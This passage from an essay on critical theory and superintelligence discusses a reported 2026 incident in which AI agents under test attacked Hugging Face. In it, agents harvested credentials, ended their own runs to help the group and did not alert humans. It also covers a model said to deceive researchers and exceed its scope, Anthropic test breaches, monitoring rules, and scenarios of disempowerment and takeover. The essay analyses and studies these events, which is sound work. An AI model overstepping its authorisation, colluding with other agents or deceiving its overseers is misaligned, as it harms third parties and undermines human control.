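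Both results come from OpenAI and are retrospective. The company says it used hindsight to make the monitors in its review better at spotting the kinds of behaviour seen in July, which is easier than detecting behaviour that has not yet occurred. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once, because a single agent that finds a way out can share it with the others.

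The most useful evidence about control is what the agents wrote. In July Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents might not have considered their work cheating. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned that it should carry on because the task was impossible and its "peers" were doing it. In the transcripts, the researchers found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

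These findings are limited because the researchers looked at only 10 to 30 transcripts to judge what the agents understood. For much of the rest, they relied on AI systems, which they admit are often unreliable, to search about 1,300 very long transcripts. Suchman might also object that printing "this is unethical" doesn't mean a program knows anything. That matters to a philosopher of mind and perhaps to a judge. But for controlling an agent, it is enough that such sentences help people predict what it will do next, and OpenAI's monitors depend on that.

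### Poor containment or unintended goals?

Commentators have explained the attack in two ways. Some blame the company. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses gaps in monitoring and governance, and its security experts say the industry still lacks agreed standards and controls. This explains why the attack could happen when it did. A team saw warning signs in May, nobody with authority understood them, and OpenAI resumed the tests in July with fewer safeguards than paying customers get. OpenAI limited the safeguards because it wanted to see the full abilities of its models, but a monitor that only reads what the agents write would not have spoiled the measurement.

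Critical theorists would probably welcome this explanation, and Feenberg's boiler example suggests a remedy. Since August, OpenAI has required monitoring whenever it trains or tests a model with access to tools that is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a severe alert goes off and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to stop the work. These rules could be the start of a technical code for AI tests. But OpenAI wrote them for itself and can change them, as boilermakers could before 1852.

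Weak containment doesn't explain why the agents went through the gap. OpenAI had no interest in an attack on Hugging Face, and the agents gained nothing from it. The agents also behaved in ways that no manager had asked for. Some stopped working on their own tasks to collect passwords and access that might be useful to the group. Others deliberately ended their own runs to find out something for the rest, even though this meant failing their tasks.

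The other explanation, that training gave the models goals their makers didn't intend, accounts for the direction and persistence of the agents' behaviour. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* calls the attack the first known case of a company losing control of its AIs so badly that they did something that would be a serious felony if a person did it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get. In its account of the attack, OpenAI recalls a similar fault its researchers described in a boat-racing program in 2016, though that boat only went round in circles inside a game.

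The incident only partly fits Bostrom's theory. He expects agents with almost any goal to seek resources, and these agents sought passwords and computing power. He also expects them to try to stay in operation, while some of these agents cut their own runs short for the benefit of others. Their choice doesn't contradict the theory, because an agent could regard the group's success as a better means to its goal than its own survival. But it shows that Bostrom's list of likely means is little help in predicting the particular steps an agent will take, as he acknowledged.

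Unintended goals don't explain the timing or the scale. OpenAI used the same kind of training for models it sells, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which Greenblatt estimates accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, yet most customers have not seen their agents form a swarm. The agents also did not escape for good. The attack faded on 12 July when many of their runs ended, and OpenAI's staff began stopping the rest once they knew what was going on. People could still stop the agents, but for eleven days nobody knew that they needed to.

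The two explanations therefore answer different questions, and OpenAI accepts both. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports OpenAI's conclusion that alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the intended goals, failed as much as security did. Narayanan and Kapoor correctly predicted that the mistaken goals would show up early, in small failures. But they also assumed that companies would notice such failures and hold back, and OpenAI carried on for six weeks.

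### Anthropic's tests and a model OpenAI held back

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April, according to the news agency Anadolu's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests were misconfigured, which may make Anthropic's case simpler than OpenAI's. If a test exposes real computers by mistake and a model attacks them because it takes them for part of the exercise, it has followed its instructions on the wrong target. Human error is then the cause, and better test design would prevent most repetitions. The case would be different if the models had reason to think the targets were real and continued. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident.

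With two companies affected, it is harder to blame one careless laboratory. But Anthropic and OpenAI train their models in similar ways and compete for the same customers, so the fact that both are affected doesn't show whether the training or the competition matters more.

OpenAI's internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra predicted trouble, and the company kept the model from the public. According to Gangwar, who summarises a Wall Street Journal report, the model failed to follow instructions in those tests, went beyond its assigned tasks and tried to deceive researchers. OpenAI put this more mildly in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. The headline on Gangwar's article presents the model as a liar, while OpenAI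 describes a product that fell short of a specification. Suchman would prefer OpenAI's wording, although it also suits the company.

OpenAI had only limited control over the model. It could decide not to sell it, but it had not managed to train it to stay within its limits. In November 2026 OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and said that the new model follows users' directions more closely in documents and spreadsheets, which is not the same as leaving other people's computers alone. Bloomberg also reports that OpenAI had recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. The release came days before Anthropic was due to list its shares, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Feenberg would want to know who will judge whether the new limits are tight enough, and what consequences that person will face for saying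 no.

### Have critical theorists responded?

No critical theorist seems to have published a response to the Hugging Face attack by November 2026. Scholars who write for journals need longer than four months, so their silence is weak evidence so far of what they think. Journalists and bloggers responded sooner. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. Its writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

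The nearest thing to a critical theorist's reaction is the blog post *What Makes a Warning Shot?*, which argues that little about the attack was new and that people should ask why it made such an impression. The question is reasonable, since researchers had spent years describing systems that cheat and few politicians had worried. The attack may have mattered more because its victim was a well-known company that could complain. But a critic who asks only this question is again studying the reaction to a danger and leaving the danger itself to others.

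## Can critical theory study superintelligence and keep its commitments?

The closest attempts at a critical theory of superintelligence come from Marxists, philosophers and AI researchers outside the Frankfurt School. These writers try to explain how people could lose control of their future, and most start with firms, governments and the competition between them, as a critical theorist would.

### A Marxist book about general AI

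Many left-wing critics treat human-level machines as a sales pitch, but *Inhuman Power* (Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff, 2019) gives them a whole chapter. Khreiche (2020) explains in *Book Review* that Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors disagree with two groups on the left. One, which includes the writer Astra Taylor, plays down automation by pointing to the badly paid people who clean the data and watch over the machines. The other, the left accelerationists, wants to take the machines from capitalists and use them to free people from wage labour. *Inhuman Power* accepts that employers use talk of automation to intimidate workers, but argues that the first group underrates what AI can do and the second trusts it too much. It holds that nobody can know how far AI will go, and that this uncertainty "can, and should, instil political vertigo".

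They therefore practise ideology critique and then take up the question that O'Sullivan and others set aside. Dyer-Witheford had reached this view long before. In *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, a 2020 interview with Dyer-Witheford, Justie says that he ended a 1999 book with the warning that "Demystification, practiced alone, leads to a dead end."

In the book, Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors also doubt that Marx's theory of labour would hold for a machine with general intelligence. Marx called machines dead labour because past workers had made them and only living workers could set them going. He thought that only living labour creates new value, so capitalists could replace many workers but never all of them. As evidence against this, the book cites AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with what looked like creativity. It concludes that general AI might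 make humanity appear "as outdated hardware unsuitable for running the inverted world of capital". Habermas had mentioned engineers with almost the same idea in 2001 before moving on to genetics.

In the interview, Dyer-Witheford expects a "slow tsunami" rather than a sudden end of work. He predicts that truck drivers will ride along with self-driving convoys and call-centre staff will fill the gaps between answering programs. People will still have jobs, but workers will matter less and less to production, until they are "a labor force without force". He compares this to landowners driving peasants off the land and into the factories, but in reverse, with capital discarding its workers over centuries. His timescale was a guess, made when he could still call AI rudimentary. By 2026, with companies selling agents that write software unaided, a timescale of centuries looks too long.

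### Capital as an automatic subject

Capital has no desires, so Dyer-Witheford needs a defence for writing as if it wanted to discard people. The first volume of Marx's *Capital* (1867) provides one by comparing two ways of using money. A weaver sells linen, buys a Bible with the proceeds and stops, because he has what he wanted. An investor spends a sum of money, M, on commodities, C, and sells them for a larger sum, M′, which equals M plus a profit. He ends with the same kind of thing he started with, only more of it, so the process has no natural stopping point, and M′ becomes the first sum in the next round.

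Marx called value that moves in this way an "automatic subject". Each investor acts deliberately, but none of them chose endless growth as a goal for society. An investor who decides he has enough will fall behind others who keep investing, so the process goes on without him. Marx had used similar language in 1844, in a passage quoted in *predictive capital*, where he says that a worker's product becomes "a power on its own confronting him". Horkheimer took up the idea in 1937, writing that the results of people's joint work seem to them "a fate beyond man's control".

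The concept lets critical theorists describe a process with a direction of its own without becoming technological determinists. People created the process under particular property laws and could in principle end it, though any one person can do little. The process also closely resembles Bostrom's machine, which pursues a single goal and gathers resources to reach it. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in 2017 that when Silicon Valley imagines superintelligence, it is really imagining capitalism.

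Marx's automatic subject resembles a superintelligent system only up to a point. It consists of millions of people buying and selling, and it has no plan. Lobbyists can notice that somebody is about to pass a law against it, but the automatic subject itself can't. A superintelligent system, if anyone built one, could notice and respond by itself. Marx's concept therefore helps explain why companies keep racing to build such a system, but it is a poor guide to what the system might do.

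### Disempowerment without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researchers Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system ever tried to take it from them. This is close to Marx's picture, though they reached it by another route.

The first is that large social systems, chiefly the economy, culture and the state, broadly give people what they want. Kulveit and colleagues call such systems "fairly aligned", borrowing the engineers' word. They add that a system can be aligned in this sense without being just.

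The second step is that people keep these systems aligned both openly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and without noticing, because the systems need them. A shop stocks coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to labour for more than a century. People overlook this second kind of influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

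Third, AI weakens both kinds of influence. A firm whose managers check every decision will lose customers to a firm that lets software decide in seconds. People will also prepare for the change before it arrives. A student who expects machines to read X-rays within ten years has less reason to spend those years learning to do it, and hospitals then have fewer radiologists to hire.

Fourth, where a system already rewards harmful conduct, AI will pursue the reward more effectively, as recommendation programs have already done with addictive content. Fifth, the systems affect one another. If people lose their wages, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But governments have listened to citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to oil states, which depend less on their citizens' taxes and are less accountable to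 them. A police force of machines would also have no officers who might refuse an order.

The last step is disempowerment, which could be relative or absolute. If it is relative, people may grow richer while their share in decisions shrinks towards nothing. If it is absolute, AI firms outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in such an economy to "cattle in an industrial farm", fed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Each AI system might still be doing exactly what its owner asked, so engineers could solve the problem of unintended goals without preventing disempowerment.

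Critical theorists should recognise much of this. Habermas described the economy and the state as systems that money and power steer, without anyone having to reach an understanding. In his 1973 book on late capitalism, he argued that when governments take over managing economic crises, the crises reappear as a loss of trust in government. Kulveit and colleagues describe the same displacement when they warn that a state income for everyone would merely shift the burden onto the state. However, Habermas assumed that governments would still need their citizens' loyalty. *Gradual Disempowerment* is about what happens when governments no longer need it, and his theory would have to be extended to cover that case.

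Critical theorists and writers on superintelligence have rarely engaged with each other's work. Kulveit and colleagues survey related work in philosophy, economics, history and sociology without mentioning any Frankfurt School theorist. They do quote one writer who describes corporations as "machines that enforce a singleness of purpose", which is close to Marx's point.

A critical theorist would have two complaints about Kulveit and colleagues' argument. First, Marcuse thought affluent societies teach people to want what the economy can sell them, so satisfied customers prove little about whether an economy serves them. Kulveit and colleagues partly accept this, saying in a footnote that culture shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them. Second, the category "humans" includes people with very different amounts of influence. Warehouse workers already have almost no influence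 over the economy, and the owners of AI companies would lose theirs last. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owners may lose it too, because AI systems will act too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise. They cite England's landed aristocrats, who entered the industrial revolution rich and lost power to entrepreneurs. That reply is reasonable but speculative, and the comparison is limited because the aristocrats lost their power to other people.

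### Small harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh tries to connect the harms critics already study with the catastrophes they doubt. She calls a risk decisive if it concerns an abrupt, large event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. A risk is accumulative if many smaller disruptions wear down a society's ability to recover, until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares accumulative risk to the buildup of greenhouse gases, where each emission is minor.

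She illustrates it with a story set in 2040. Software has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Governments watch everyone, and people can no longer tell real recordings from faked ones. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people can't cooperate to restore order because they no longer believe anything they hear. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

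A decisive catastrophe begins with one superintelligent system that can reach almost everything, while an accumulative one begins with many ordinary systems that each damage one part of society, which weakens the other parts.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity ending. She answers that today's world is far more interconnected, citing Covid-19 as a local crisis that soon disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered within a few years, which supports the objection. Her story is a thought experiment, and she doesn't estimate how likely such a collapse is. Still, she gives critics of surveillance and deepfakes a reason to ask where those harms could lead if several worsened at once.

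### Where are the people who resist?

Jedlička (2026), who shares critical theory's dislike of determinism, makes the sharpest criticism of both accounts. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička welcomes the gradual scenarios for including society but says they remain technologically deterministic. In both, feedback only makes matters worse, and people look on as they lose their work and influence, while nothing they do changes the direction.

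But people have resisted new technology before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines from 1830. Screenwriters have struck for rules on AI, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike. Jedlička expects AI to create one bloc of people who depend on it for income and another of people who have lost their jobs to it, and he thinks the two could fight, perhaps violently. He also doubts that any loss of control would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. The European Union has a stronger tradition of workers' rights than the United States and might absorb the shock better, and China's government keeps a tighter hold on its companies.

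His own proposal is to separate two meanings of "singularity". The technological singularity is Good's intelligence explosion. A "social singularity" happens when people expect the technological one so strongly that their reaction changes the course of events before it arrives. They might stop the technology, which would make the forecast self-defeating. The laboratories' pauses in 2026 were a faint version of this, since they happened partly because people expected worse to come.

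The charge of determinism is only partly right. Kulveit and colleagues explain the spread of AI by competition, and they cite Dafoe, so they are not nomological determinists in Bimber's terms. But Jedlička says that by determinism he also means a way of building scenarios that favours technical momentum. In this looser sense he has a point, because a scenario in which nobody fights back leaves out class struggle, which Marx thought drove history.

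But resistance also has to succeed. Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before an uprising interrupted them. Kulveit and colleagues do consider revolt, and fear that a government with AI police could predict protests and break them up. They also think protest has worked partly because rulers needed the protesters. If so, a strike by radiologists will achieve more while hospitals still depend on them than it would afterwards, and Jedlička's objection becomes a reason to organise early.

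### A fixed future that people can still prevent

Jedlička's self-defeating forecast is an old problem for anyone who warns of disaster. The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy has built a theory around it, which he calls enlightened doomsaying. His book on the subject, published in French in 2002 and in English as *How to Think About Catastrophe* (Dupuy, 2022), is mainly about why people who know that a catastrophe is coming fail to act.

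Dupuy argues that catastrophe doesn't seem urgent because most people imagine the future as a tree with many branches, where there is always a branch without the catastrophe. He proposes that they instead imagine the future as fixed, place themselves after the disaster, and look back to ask what they could have done. He calls this projected time. It differs from fatalism because he thinks the future becomes necessary only once it has happened.

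Dupuy wants an announcement of disaster that stays true even though it helps to prevent the disaster. The biblical prophet Jonah faced this problem when God told him to announce the destruction of Nineveh. On Dupuy's reading, Jonah ran away because he foresaw that the people would repent, God would spare them, and he would look like a false prophet. Dupuy's solution is to keep a small uncertainty, so that the disaster remains part of the future and could still happen by accident. His model is nuclear deterrence, in which the war everybody fears has to remain possible in order to frighten them. He also thinks that averted disasters keep a kind of reality. *Reasoning the Disaster* (Simmons, 2016) quotes him as saying of a catastrophe that did not occur that "it will forever remain true that it could have taken place".

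Dupuy took much of this from Günther Anders, who campaigned against nuclear weapons. In a parable by Anders that Dupuy likes to retell, Noah grows tired of being ignored and puts on mourning clothes. When people ask who has died, he tells them that they have, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to help him build the ark, so that what Noah said may become false.

Horkheimer would probably have liked the carpenter, who foresees an event in order to change it. But Habermas asks speakers to mean what they say, and someone who announces a disaster as certain while hoping to be wrong comes close to manipulating her listeners. Some of them may also hear only the certainty and give up. The method suits climate change best, where scientists agree on the danger and people lack the will to act. With superintelligence, people disagree about whether the danger exists, and asking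 them to imagine it as fixed assumes that it does. A conditional forecast seems more honest and has most of the same effect.

Dupuy says less about AI than his theory might suggest. His Stanford profile, *Jean-Pierre Dupuy*, lists nuclear weapons, climate change and runaway technologies such as genome editing among the dangers that concern him. He has since worried more about slow disasters. In *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement* (2022), he writes that the thing to fear most may be a long downward spiral of present evils, to which people will adapt, rather than one great catastrophe that ends them. He had climate change in mind, but the idea also fits Kulveit and colleagues' view of AI. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he warns that people who believe they hold the world's salvation in their hands may grow more arrogant, which applies well to executives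 who think only they can build AI safely.

### The sudden case

None of these writers helps much with the event Bostrom feared most, in which one system escapes its makers and quickly outmanoeuvres everyone else. In Dyer-Witheford's account, machines never disobey capital. Kulveit and colleagues leave the sudden case aside because others have studied it. Kasirzadeh accepts it as a separate danger that needs different remedies, and proposes international inspection of the most advanced AI, as for nuclear weapons, alongside many regulators who watch particular sectors for accumulating harm. Jedlička says his argument doesn't rule out AI systems trying to take control. Dupuy offers a way of talking about catastrophes but has no view on which machines could cause one.

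The omission matters for policy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents, with no single defining event. On that account, much of the remedy comes after AI is deployed, through managing how society adopts it and making sure people can still meet their needs. Measures of that kind, such as unemployment benefits, would not stop a system that escapes during a laboratory's own tests.

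The slow version appeals to people who think about society because institutions cause it, so existing theories of institutions can explain it. The sudden version depends on what a machine can do, which no theory of institutions can settle.

The two versions are connected, though, and critical theorists could study the connection. Suppose a company lets an agent pay suppliers up to £1,000 without asking anyone. Its rivals set their limits at £10,000 and get their parts sooner, so the company raises its own, and within a few years most payments go out without any employee seeing them. This is gradual disempowerment on a small scale. If the agent also has a goal that its makers didn't intend, it can now spend far more money pursuing it. A theorist could find out who raised the limit, who objected, and what happened to them.

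In essays on nanotechnology, Dupuy argued that people may lose control of their inventions by design, because engineers have come to value machines that surprise them. Companies that train agents to keep going without instructions are selling machines of this kind. The break-in at Hugging Face falls between the two types of risk, because it was quick but many agents carried it out.

### The case for attending to present harms

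A critical theorist could reply that her tradition should decline the subject, and her best argument depends little on whether superintelligence is possible. In a 1985 essay, Nancy Fraser adopted the young Marx's description of critical theory as the self-clarification of the struggles and wishes of the age. On this view, a theorist begins with people who are already fighting something and helps them understand it. People denied sickness benefit by a program, for example, can tell her what happened, correct her mistakes, and use what she writes at their appeal. Nobody has lived under a superintelligent machine, so a theorist who speaks for all humanity against one has nobody to correct her and may sound like the executives who claim to be humanity's guardians.

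Marxists can add that capital is already a system beyond anyone's control. Dyer-Witheford borrows the phrase "present tense" for the politics of AI that people face now, including insecure work, surveillance, propaganda and policing. Bringing the companies responsible under democratic control would also go a long way towards ending the race to superintelligence, without anyone having to settle questions about machine intelligence.

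This argument is more serious than the claim that talk of extinction distracts people, for which the evidence so far is weak. But some of the struggles of the age are now over superintelligence. Some of the protests Jedlička lists aim to halt development of the most advanced systems, and Dyer-Witheford, who wants people to refuse AI under its present owners, welcomed the computer scientist Stuart Russell's warnings of existential danger as common ground. The movement is small, and a theorist needn't adopt every small group's fears. Still, critical theory doesn't always wait for the victims to speak. When Habermas wrote about genetic enhancement, he argued on behalf of designed children who did not yet exist.

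Kasirzadeh replies that the line between social and existential risks is a mistake, and that people on both sides draw it. She mentions Geoffrey Hinton, who told CNN that his worries were different from those of Timnit Gebru, which he did not think "existentially serious". If small harms can add up to a catastrophe, Hinton and Gebru are studying parts of one process. This is a good answer to critics who call all talk of catastrophe a fantasy, but a poor one to the theorist who declines to study superintelligence, because she can say that by fighting surveillance and insecure work she is already preventing those harms from adding up.

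Her reply fails only for the sudden case, and some remedies for present harms would help there too. A law that makes companies record what their software does, and name a person with the authority to switch it off, would help a claimant challenge a refusal and help an inspector catch an agent that has left its test environment. Other remedies would not help, because an audit showing that a hiring program treats women fairly doesn't show whether the same company's agents stay within their limits. Telling the two kinds of remedy apart requires thinking through how a sudden loss of control would happen.
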